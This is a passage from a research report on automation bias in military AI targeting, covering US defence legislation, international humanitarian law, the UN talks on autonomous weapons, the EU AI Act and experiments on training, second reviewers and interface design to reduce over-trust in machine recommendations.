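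Both bills make allowances for cases in which people do not have minutes to decide. Kelly's would not prohibit weapons that intercept incoming threats under human supervision. Schiff's would exempt supervised local defense against sudden attacks from advance review, unless the engagement zone includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure.

### Legal status in December 2026

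On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for the authorization act. The committee said the text was based on the bill it had reported on 16 June and the bill the House had passed on 22 July. The House version of this text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), had the same date and a blank space for the bill number. Both chambers still had to approve the text, and the president still had to sign it.

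Its table of contents no longer lists the House pilot program on proof of human authorization under Title II, the research and testing title where the House committee had put it. A neighbouring pilot program on data security for AI systems is still listed there. Negotiators may have dropped the authorization program or moved it to another title.

The provisions most relevant to automation bias were elsewhere in the earlier bills. They include the House's section 1524, on updating policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems, and the Senate's section 1653, on human oversight of the use of force. This report does not establish whether these provisions survived the negotiation, or in what wording. The separate bills by Gillibrand, Kelly and Schiff went to the Senate Armed Services Committee when they were introduced, and the committee's text included parts of Kelly's. As of 8 December, the negotiated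 act was not yet law, and Directive 3000.09 was still a policy that the Pentagon could revise on its own authority.

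## International rules and the rules of other states

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to check their targets. The main treaty is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which dates from 1977 and has more than 170 parties. The United States, Israel and Turkey are not parties, but the United States accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions before an attack. Most international lawyers regard that duty as customary law, which binds every state.

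### Precautions before an attack

Article 57 of the protocol applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and tactics that minimize harm to civilians, refrain from attacking if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, or whether a house or school is in military use, the attacker must presume that the person or building is civilian.

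Suppose the colonel who approves the strike on the mislabelled truck has a second image, taken an hour later, that plainly shows a water tanker. The colonel may treat the software's label as evidence, but opening the second image takes a minute, so the Article 57 duty to do "everything feasible" to verify the target almost certainly includes opening it. Jovchevski and colleagues' definition of automation bias also requires that contrary evidence be within reach, so an approval that fits that definition will often be hard to defend under Article 57.

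Much depends on the word "feasible", which states usually take to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. If 12 analysts each work ten hours a day and together receive 1,000 target nominations a day, they have 7.2 minutes for each nomination. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, they can finish only 480, and the commander needs 25 analysts or a shorter list. A commander who approves all 1,000 might argue that longer checks were not feasible. That defence is weak for planned strikes on buildings, because the commander chose the number of targets, but it is much stronger for a crew with an incoming missile on its radar.

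The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so relying on a system with a good record in similar conditions may be lawful even when the system turns out to be wrong. But a known weakness raises the standard of care. If tests have shown that the detector confuses tankers with launchers at dusk, a commander who has seen the results should ask for another image at dusk. Article 57 could therefore require limits on workload, independent evidence or training in a system's failures. These are inferences from a general duty, and a government can dispute each of them.

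Enforcement is weak. The attacker's own state usually investigates, and it may owe compensation for a violation. War crimes prosecutors generally have to prove intent or knowledge, and an officer who sincerely believed what the screen showed had neither.

### Weapon reviews and target-list software

Article 36 applies earlier, before a weapon reaches the troops. A state that develops or acquires a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The reviewing lawyers consider how forces will normally use the weapon. If an exercise shows that a staff working at wartime speed accepts most of the software's wrong nominations, that is part of normal use, and the reviewers could make approval conditional on a cap on nominations per analyst. The article does not require such an exercise. Each state chooses its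 own review method, and no outside body checks the result.

Lawyers disagree about whether the review duty covers decision support. On the narrow view, a means of warfare is something that injures or destroys, together with the equipment that delivers it, so a howitzer counts but Maven, which ranks targets, does not. Its supporters argue that if everything that informs an attack counted, governments would have to review maps and radios. Lawyers who take the wider view reply that "means or method" must cover more than "weapon", and that software that determines which buildings an army hits can affect civilians more than the choice of shell. The wider view is most convincing for software that nominates particular targets, and much less convincing for a general-purpose database that a targeting staff happens to use.

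The UN talks on autonomous weapons have complicated this dispute. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines the description that government experts adopted in September 2026. The description covers a combination of weapons and "technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which would have excluded, in Sari's example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery that can fire without it. Sari argues that without this requirement, assets that are not weapons may need an Article 36 review simply because they can feed into an autonomous weapon's targeting, though it is not clear that governments intended this.

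The new wording would still not cover Maven when a colonel approves each target and a howitzer crew fires. It might cover the same detection model once an army connects that model to a drone that attacks on its own. The duty to review the software would then depend on what it was connected to, even if it made the same mistakes in both settings.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

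The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It says that states should train personnel who "use or approve the use of" military AI so that they understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make judgments in context and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". This includes senior officers who approve the use of a system as well as analysts who use it. The declaration covers military AI in general, so it applies whether or not a system counts as a weapon.

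The declaration's drawback is that it creates no legal duty. Nobody inspects endorsing governments or tests their compliance. The declaration also relies on training as the remedy for automation bias, and a government could meet its wording on training with a single afternoon of slide presentations. The next section discusses experiments that bear on whether better courses would work.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar commitments. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 states endorsed a Blueprint for Action. It calls for appropriate human involvement and for personnel who can understand, explain, trace and trust what the systems produce. "Trust" is an odd goal without a qualification, because an analyst facing a bad recommendation needs a reason to distrust it. The blueprint is voluntary, and support has since shrunk. At the third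 summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China were not among them.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A group of governmental experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting "elements of an instrument". The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is unusually direct in saying that states should implement "measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias." It addresses bias in data separately, and also calls for realistic testing, training and understandable interfaces.

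The draft does not specify what counts as a measure, so either a lecture or a redesigned screen would qualify. It also applies only to lethal autonomous weapons, and the word "should" makes the sentence a recommendation. In *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, objected to the recommendatory wording and wanted to delete the phrase that distinguishes these steps from states' legal obligations. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep the references to preventing and mitigating bias.

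Delegates argued over the qualifier on 3 September 2026, the day before the group finished. An automatic transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the exchange. The chair's latest draft had replaced "as much as possible" with "as feasible" in the two paragraphs on bias. Britain thought the change weakened them, and Switzerland feared it left too much flexibility. Norway said that "should" already made the measures an encouragement and that the old wording did not require the impossible. The American delegate then proposed having no qualifier. Britain agreed, and the chair removed "feasible" but left the paragraphs open.

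The paragraphs on testing, bias and automation bias stayed open because the United States had a second concern. It wanted them to state their purpose, which it saw as compliance with the law of armed conflict. Pakistan, Ireland and Switzerland were willing to consider this, though Switzerland added that the measures might also be useful for other purposes. Switzerland's point matters for automation bias because a paragraph concerned solely with legal compliance could leave out friendly fire. When a Patriot crew mistakenly shoots down an allied jet, the error may break no rule that protects civilians, but it is the kind of error that a measure against over-trust should prevent.

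A less conspicuous change that day concerned the earlier draft's requirement that states ensure people understood a system's capabilities and limitations. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained in the United Nations transcript of the morning session that understanding is difficult to ensure, so under the new version states would ensure only that the system "can be understood". This is a reasonable concession to what a government can prove, but it shifts the duty from what the operator understands to a property of the equipment. An operator with a clear manual and an intelligible display can still approve a target without consulting either.

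The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting held the following week, records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Any wording on automation bias in the final report did not become law through its adoption. Another United Nations transcript records Turkey's statement before the adoption that the elements created no new obligations and that it would conduct legal reviews only as its own obligations required. Turkey added that the references to control and human judgment set no standard beyond existing law.

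In the same session the chair stated for the record that the description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. On that reading, an air defence battery with an automatic mode would probably be covered even while its crew confirms every shot. A rule on automation bias would then apply to some semi-automatic operation, the mode in which several of the known Patriot errors happened. It would still not apply to software that can only make recommendations.

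The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wanted more than the draft offered. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorses the provisions on human judgement and control and on testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". It also recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The paper does not mention automation bias or decision support, but restricting targets to such objects would reduce the harm done when an operator accepts an outdated target label without checking. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning, for example, may carry families by the afternoon, and the restriction would rule it out as a target.

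The treaty's members met in November to decide what would follow. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The expert group instead has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), "negotiate" was changed to "elaborate" on the last morning, after Russia reportedly refused the stronger verb. Løvold is a critic of both governments, but the written outcome largely matches his account. Even if the talks succeed, a binding UN rule on automation bias is at least two years away, and under the current definition it would not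 cover target lists that a person approves.

### The EU AI Act and national policies

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most enforceable text on automation bias, but it excludes armed forces. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in policing or hiring. Providers must supply these systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on their output automatically or too much. The act calls this tendency automation bias and gives particular attention to systems that make recommendations for human decisions. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026,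 but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells one image-recognition product to a police force and an army, the act can apply to the police version but not to the army's. The company might build the same oversight features into both to save money, but the act gives the army no right to them.

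The AI Act's duty on automation bias is weak even for civilian use. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the law should require only awareness of the bias or regulate the risk directly. They also argue that the focus on providers neglects causes in a system's design and the context of its use. For example, a software company cannot stop a police chief from giving each officer 300 matches a day. Laux and Ruschemeier propose technical standards that draw on current research and hold both providers and users accountable. Their doubts about relying on awareness deserve to be taken seriously, because Dzindolet's participants trusted an aid more after learning why it might err.

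The act has one stricter rule, which covers systems that identify a person remotely from a face or other bodily feature. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This comes closer to a real check on a target nomination than anything in the military texts, because it specifies what must be done and by how many people, and an inspector can ask for their names.

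At the UN preparatory meeting, Russia maintained that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Britain has set out its own in JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024 on dependable AI. The directive applies five ethical principles that the ministry published in 2022. One is that AI systems and their outputs "must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals", with the means of understanding built into the design. This wording is stronger than the UN chair's "can be understood", and it covers decision support as well as weapons. The directive binds the ministry's military and civilian staff, and suppliers through their contracts. Designated senior officers are responsible for compliance in each major part of the ministry. Someone injured in a strike could not sue on the basis of the directive alone, and the ministry can rewrite it, as the Pentagon can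 rewrite Directive 3000.09.

France's Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, published an opinion in 2021 that rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons and accepted partly autonomous ones under conditions. It said that commanders should limit the targets, area and duration of a mission, and that personnel should receive suitable training. The limits on missions reduce the number of decisions that a machine makes unchecked. But the opinion is about weapons, so it gives little guidance to an analyst reviewing a decision support system's ranked list of buildings.

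| Text | Duty most relevant to over-trust | Whom it binds | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | Do "everything feasible to verify" the target | Attackers from member states; others through custom | National investigations, claims between states, rarely prosecution |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 36 | Review new weapons, means and methods of warfare | Member states | Each state reviews its own |
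| Political Declaration | Train users and approvers to mitigate automation bias | Endorsing states, politically only | None |
| REAIM blueprint, 2024 | Ensure that personnel can understand and trace outputs | Endorsing states, politically only | None |
| UN draft, December 2025 | Prevent and mitigate automation bias in autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias | Providers of high-risk civilian systems | Regulators and fines |
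| JSP 936 | Ensure that the relevant people understand systems and outputs | British defence staff; suppliers by contract | Internal management |
| French ethics opinion, 2021 | Limit the mission and train personnel | Nobody directly; it advises the minister | None |

### From the text to the console

An investigator can use these texts to establish who owed a duty and whether they completed the required steps, but not how the reviewers behaved. A ministry that sends its officers on a course about automation bias has done what the Political Declaration recommends, even if those officers go on to approve many wrong nominations. None of the texts in the table sets a catch rate or requires anyone to measure one, and neither do the American bills.

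*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, warns that simply putting a person in front of a machine does not automatically reduce the risks. Giving that person a rule to follow does not automatically reduce them either. The US Army and the US Navy belong to the same department and are bound by the same law of war, yet Kahn and colleagues found in their 2024 comparison of the Patriot and Aegis systems that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways. The difference lay in each service's training, processes and internal policies, which an outsider could not have inferred from their shared legal duties.

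## Experiments on training and on adding reviewers

Governments that have promised to address automation bias have mostly promised training. Training works if it leads people to reject more of a machine's wrong recommendations without rejecting many more of its right ones. Few researchers have tested such training on soldiers, so most of the evidence comes from students, doctors and volunteers.

### Aircraft identification by civilians and cadets

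In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave a simple military task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's by comparing features such as the wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. Once they had answered, they usually received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

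Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, using a short quiz and questions about their experience with and exposure to the technology. People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know a little about a subject to overrate their understanding of it. The pattern suggests that a short introductory course could make people defer to AI more, but the survey compared different people at one time, so it does not show how taking a course affects someone.

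A switching rate also doesn't show by itself that people relied too much on the machine, since the advice was often right. A supplementary analysis gives better evidence by counting only the switches that changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of these switches that were corrections rose from about 50% at low levels of AI background to nearly 70% at high levels. At least in that group, people with more AI background made better choices about when to switch. They may not be better at judging their own performance, however. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people with more AI literacy overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT more than novices did.

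In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of rounds with AI advice and civilians in 9.0%. The denominators include rounds where the advice was right. A statistical model limited to rounds with wrong advice predicted rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

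Cadets also paid more attention than civilians did to how well the source had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the source was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when its testing was described as unfinished. Civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%. In the experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, so the cadets gained nothing from heeding it, but the habit would be valuable in an army that publishes honest test results.

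The evidence on algorithm aversion is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets failed to follow right advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them readier to accept good advice. But the cadet figure seems to include rounds in which the cadet had agreed with the AI from the start, because the analysis uses 516 trials and there were about 519 easy rounds with AI advice in total (236 cadets × five easy rounds × 44% with advice). If it does, a cadet who was right, received right advice and changed nothing was counted as averse to the algorithm. The 44.4% would then not be a false override rate, and it could not show whether cadets reject too much good advice.

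Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains why the cadets did better than the civilians when the advice was wrong, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, and the 236 cadets in the study volunteered from among 529 invited by the course director. More cadets than civilians had an education in science or engineering (59% compared with 36%). The researchers surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets three years later, when AI tools were far more familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's knowledge had not changed enough to matter, which is doubtful for people in their early twenties.

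The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, in a task with only two possible answers. Someone who is nearly guessing has little reason to stick to a first answer. Still, the gap between the groups remained when the researchers controlled for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. But AI background had no detectable effect of its own in that model, which weakens the idea that lessons about AI produced the gap. To separate training from selection, the academy could assign half of a year's intake to a course at random, or test the same cadets on arrival and again before they graduate.

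The 8.3% could be too low or too high for operational work, because a targeting staff works under different conditions. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes over the whole survey, identified still pictures and faced no consequences if they were wrong. They knew the machine only from a one-sentence description, and it was wrong about as often as it was right. An analyst may use the same software for months and see it succeed nearly every time, which tends to increase complacency. But the analyst usually has more than ten seconds and can ask a colleague or open another report. The survey also could not measure omission errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

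### Lessons about the bias and rehearsed failures

A stronger test is to give similar people different training. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 144 students flew a simulated aircraft alone or in pairs. An automated aid announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and issued instructions. In each session it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

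One group of students was told that they could check the aid's instructions, and a second group was told that they had to. The remaining students also had to check, and were taught that people tend to over-rely on automation, what errors this causes and how to prevent them.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| "You can check" | 3.84 | 36% |
| "You must check" | 3.31 | 45% |
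| Explanation of the bias, and "you must check" | 2.59 | 57% |

Only the explanation produced a statistically reliable improvement. The students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, even though a glance at another part of the screen would have exposed the errors. Skitka counted only responses to the planted errors, so the students may also have become more likely to reject correct instructions. They also took the test straight after the lesson, so their results are weak evidence of how an officer would behave six months after a course.

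None of the training reduced omission errors, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same result when they published the experiment in 2000. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. In a separate experiment in the NASA report, people with an aid missed an average of 2.44 of six such events, compared with 0.18 of the same six for people who had never had an aid. Having the aid caused most of the misses, although people with it still performed better overall.

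A wrong instruction reminds the trainee of the lesson, but nothing does so when the aid stays silent, and the trainee has to keep scanning the gauges while steering. An analyst who has to search the picture outside Maven's yellow boxes faces the same difficulty.

Trainees can also experience failures instead of just hearing about them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with engineering students who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. All the students had practised finding faults by hand and had been told that the aid might fail. For half of them, the aid gave no alarm for two of ten faults during training. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth of 14 faults and misdiagnosed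 the last.

When the automation first missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures overlooked it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. At the second miss, the figures were 22% and 18%. The students who had only heard about failures had apparently learned from the first real miss what the others had learned in training. A military staff would much rather learn this in an exercise, since its first real miss might be a launcher firing on its own troops. The analysis included only 23 students, and the 18% represents two people.

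Experiencing missed faults did not protect students against the false diagnosis. About three quarters followed it, with no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which trainees experienced false diagnoses instead of missed alarms. Those trainees later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid gave no alarm. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function that failed. A course for target analysts would need to include objects that the software missed, objects that it mislabelled and targets that it ranked badly, because practice with one kind of failure may do little to prepare analysts for the others.

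Most of the students who followed the false diagnosis had skipped some of the relevant readings, as the attention account of automation bias predicts. But about a fifth had looked at every reading needed to prove the diagnosis wrong and still followed it, so incomplete checking does not explain their error.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is true if prevention means eliminating the errors, but it is too pessimistic if it discourages armies from training that reduces them. Skitka's explanation and Bahner's missed alarms both reduced one kind of error.

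### AI literacy teaching

Recent trials have used a chatbot instead of a cockpit aid, and the training has consisted of lessons in how AI works and where it fails. The results depend heavily on what the lessons cover.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils aged 18 or 19 to read either a general introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text on its workings, limitations and proper use. The pupils then solved eight mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's advice, which was wrong for half of them. Readers of the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 36.8% of the right advice, compared with 19.1% in the other group, a statistically significant difference.

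Suppose a targeting staff reacted to a lesson as the pupils did and used software that was right nine times in ten. If we take both differences at face value, the false override rate would rise by 17.7 percentage points and the catch rate by 7.2. The lesson would then do more good than harm only if one wrongful strike counted as worse than about 22 missed targets. Pupils who took longer over wrong advice accepted less of it, but those who took longer over right advice also rejected more of it, which suggests general suspicion rather than better judgment.

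Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a brief warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced over-reliance. That warning identified when to be careful, whereas the Estonian text covered limitations in general. Readers of the Estonian text did not report knowing significantly more about those limitations than the control group did.

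Warning people how often the machine errs can also help. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked students to classify fictitious tissue samples with advice from a biased AI. Telling them that the AI was wrong 20% of the time reduced their acceptance of its errors more than telling them it was right 80% of the time. In a later experiment, people who were warned and had the AI's advice still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

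Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested a similar idea in *Interacting with fallible AI*, with a worse result. They told some of their 131 participants to stay sceptical and review each piece of AI advice, and this group performed worse than those given neutral instructions. In TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from the researchers' university, Peters adds that the instruction had "hardly any impact" on how people used the advice.

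The difficulty of the tasks may explain the disagreement. Vicente and Matute's students only had to judge whether a sample had more dark cells or more light ones. Peters and Scharlau asked people to tell photographs from AI-generated images, or to sort shapes by rules they had to work out themselves, and in pilot tests some people did little better than chance. A warning helps people who can find the error once they look for it, but an analyst who cannot read radar imagery gains little from a reminder to examine it critically.

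Practice may therefore matter more than warnings. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop. The pupils predicted whether a question would get a useful answer from a chatbot, asked it, judged the answer and tried again if necessary. Two days later they worked on science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and some of these questions left out essential information. The workshop pupils accepted 51.5% of the incomplete questions, compared with 66.7% among pupils who had not attended. After accepting one, the workshop pupils were also about twice as likely to ask a follow-up question (59.2% against 27.9%). Both groups accepted good questions at similar rates, and the workshop pupils judged the chatbot's answers more accurately.

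This looks like the improvement in discrimination that the Estonian text did not produce. But the researchers assigned pupils by school class rather than at random, and 27 workshop pupils missed the test. Accepting a poorly worded question is also a less serious mistake than acting on a wrong answer.

People can still be misled by faulty AI advice after a long course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, including practice in evaluating AI output critically. Each diagnosed six invented patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors whose recommendations were sound scored 84.9%, while those whose recommendations contained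 deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how much it helped, and untrained doctors might have done worse.

People may also fail to notice when a machine has misled them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's limitations, then had them diagnose a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy did not change, but they did not reliably distinguish good influence from bad. An instructor who asks officers after an exercise whether the software misled them will probably get unreliable answers.

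### Whether a second person catches the error

Armies often respond to the risk of error by requiring another person's signature. Skitka's flight experiment tested whether a second person reduces errors. In 48 sessions a student worked alone, and in another 48 two students worked as pilot and co-pilot, both responsible for monitoring the instruments. The pairs made no fewer omission or commission errors than the students who worked alone.

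Two people checking independently would have caught far more than the pairs did. Across all sessions, 31% of the unannounced events went unnoticed. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, so pairs would have missed about 0.6 of the six events instead of nearly two. With 48 sessions of each kind, a difference that large would have been hard to overlook. For the wrong instructions, sessions averaged 3.25 commission errors, or 54%, whereas two independent checkers who could each stop a mistake would have let through about 29%.

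The co-pilots were given multiplication problems to simulate their other duties, and only the pilot could press the response buttons. The result therefore applies best to a busy colleague who looks at the same display, which is a realistic situation in a headquarters, and less well to a reviewer whose only job is to check. A companion study with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it did not compare them with solo pilots.

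One explanation in Skitka's report is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort on a shared task. In an earlier experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in detecting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. An analyst who knows that a major will review the file may check it less carefully, while the major may assume that the analyst has already done the work. People can also shift responsibility to software. In Skitka's experiment on solo monitoring, participants who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

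Two reviewers are independent if one is still likely to catch an error the other has missed. Suppose a second analyst receives the file on the mislabelled water tanker with the label "launcher", a high ranking and a colleague's approval already on the screen. To reject the label, the second analyst must contradict both the software and the colleague, using the same evidence that persuaded the colleague. If the second analyst instead has to identify the object from the image without seeing the label or the approval, a disagreement would be evidence that the first identification may be wrong.

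Two analysts who judge the same image separately can still make the same mistake. If a tanker looks like a launcher from that angle, both may misidentify it, and a third analyst probably would too. An independent check requires a different source, such as a later image or a report from someone who knows the site. The EU requires two people to verify a face match separately, but this rule would offer less protection if both saw the same blurred photograph and confidence score.

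An army could measure how independent its reviewers are by planting wrong nominations in an exercise. Suppose examiners plant 100, and each of two analysts would catch 30 alone. If the second analyst catches 21 of the 70 that the first misses, also 30%, their errors are independent and together they stop 51. If the second catches only seven of the 70, together they stop 37, and most of the second analyst's catches duplicate the first's. The examiners should also count wrongly rejected targets, since a second analyst adds to those.

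### Red teams, rotation, practice and qualification

Military organisations have other ways to change how people use a system. Experiments provide direct evidence about some of them but very little about others.

A red team plays the adversary to expose weaknesses. Before an army fields a target detector, a red team can try to fool it with decoys and camouflage, and trainers can then teach analysts about the failures it finds. During exercises, the team can also add wrong nominations to the analysts' queue. Bahner's experiment, a small test of this second use, suggests that planted failures help against failures of the same kind. Planting only wrong labels might therefore not reduce omission errors. The red team should also score the staff on the correct nominations they reject.

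Rotation moves analysts between tasks or systems before they get used to one system being right. The idea is plausible, but Skitka and Bahner kept each participant in one role, so their experiments do not show whether rotation helps. Rotation also loses knowledge of particular systems. An analyst who has worked with one detector for a year may know that it confuses tankers with launchers at dusk, and a newcomer has to learn this again.

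More evidence supports manual practice. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. The most accurate people were also more willing to follow a thoroughly tested AI than an unfinished one (20% against 16%), while the least accurate made little distinction. These are correlations, but they are consistent with the earlier calculation of the benefit of better unaided judgment.

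Skills can also fade while a machine does the work. AInauten's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* summarises an MIT study of 67 people who spent four weeks judging whether news-style headlines and images were real. Help from AI assistants made them 21% more likely to judge correctly, but by the fourth week their unaided performance on new images had fallen by 15.3%. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, an experiment with about 200 people, those who had worked with a biased AI kept making more of its characteristic errors after the researchers took it away. An analyst may therefore need practice without the software partly to unlearn its mistakes. That practice would have to use cases with known answers, because an analyst who has absorbed the software's bias will feel confident in wrong answers.

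Practice by hand is not enough on its own, though, because people who have the skill to catch an error may not use it when a machine gives them an answer. Bahner's students spent a four-hour session learning to identify and manage faults manually, and about three quarters of them still followed the false diagnosis.

Qualification standards would require analysts to pass a test before they use a system. A certificate of attendance would be too weak a requirement, since it would have qualified all the doctors in Pakistan, who had each completed their 20 hours of training. Questionnaires are also a poor substitute for a test. In Clerc's study, pupils' answers about their attitudes to AI and their thinking habits did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot. A more useful standard would set a minimum catch rate and a maximum false override rate on planted cases, and require analysts to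 retake the test after major software updates.

Such a test has to be long enough that analysts are unlikely to pass by luck. If the pass mark is 12 catches out of 20 planted errors, an analyst whose true catch rate is 50% will pass about a quarter of the time. With 100 planted errors and a pass mark of 60, the chance drops to about 3%. If planted errors make up a tenth of the nominations, as in the earlier examples, the analyst would have to review 1,000 nominations to qualify. An army would probably have to spread the test over several exercises.

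## Experiments on interface design

Unlike training, which takes place beforehand, interface measures change what analysts see and do while they are deciding, and they reach everyone who uses the software. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts most approaches to over-reliance into those that push users to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help users understand how reliable the system is. These two groups roughly match the attention and deference accounts of automation bias.

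Nearly all the experiments used volunteers and civilian tasks, such as pricing used cars. They are still useful because most recorded how people responded to both right and wrong advice, which is enough to calculate the catch rate and the false override rate.

### Explanations

An explanation gives the system's reasons beside its recommendation. A target file might list a truck's length, four axles and distance from an old launch site as the reasons the software labelled it a launcher. Explanations are meant to lead analysts to reject advice that rests on bad reasons.

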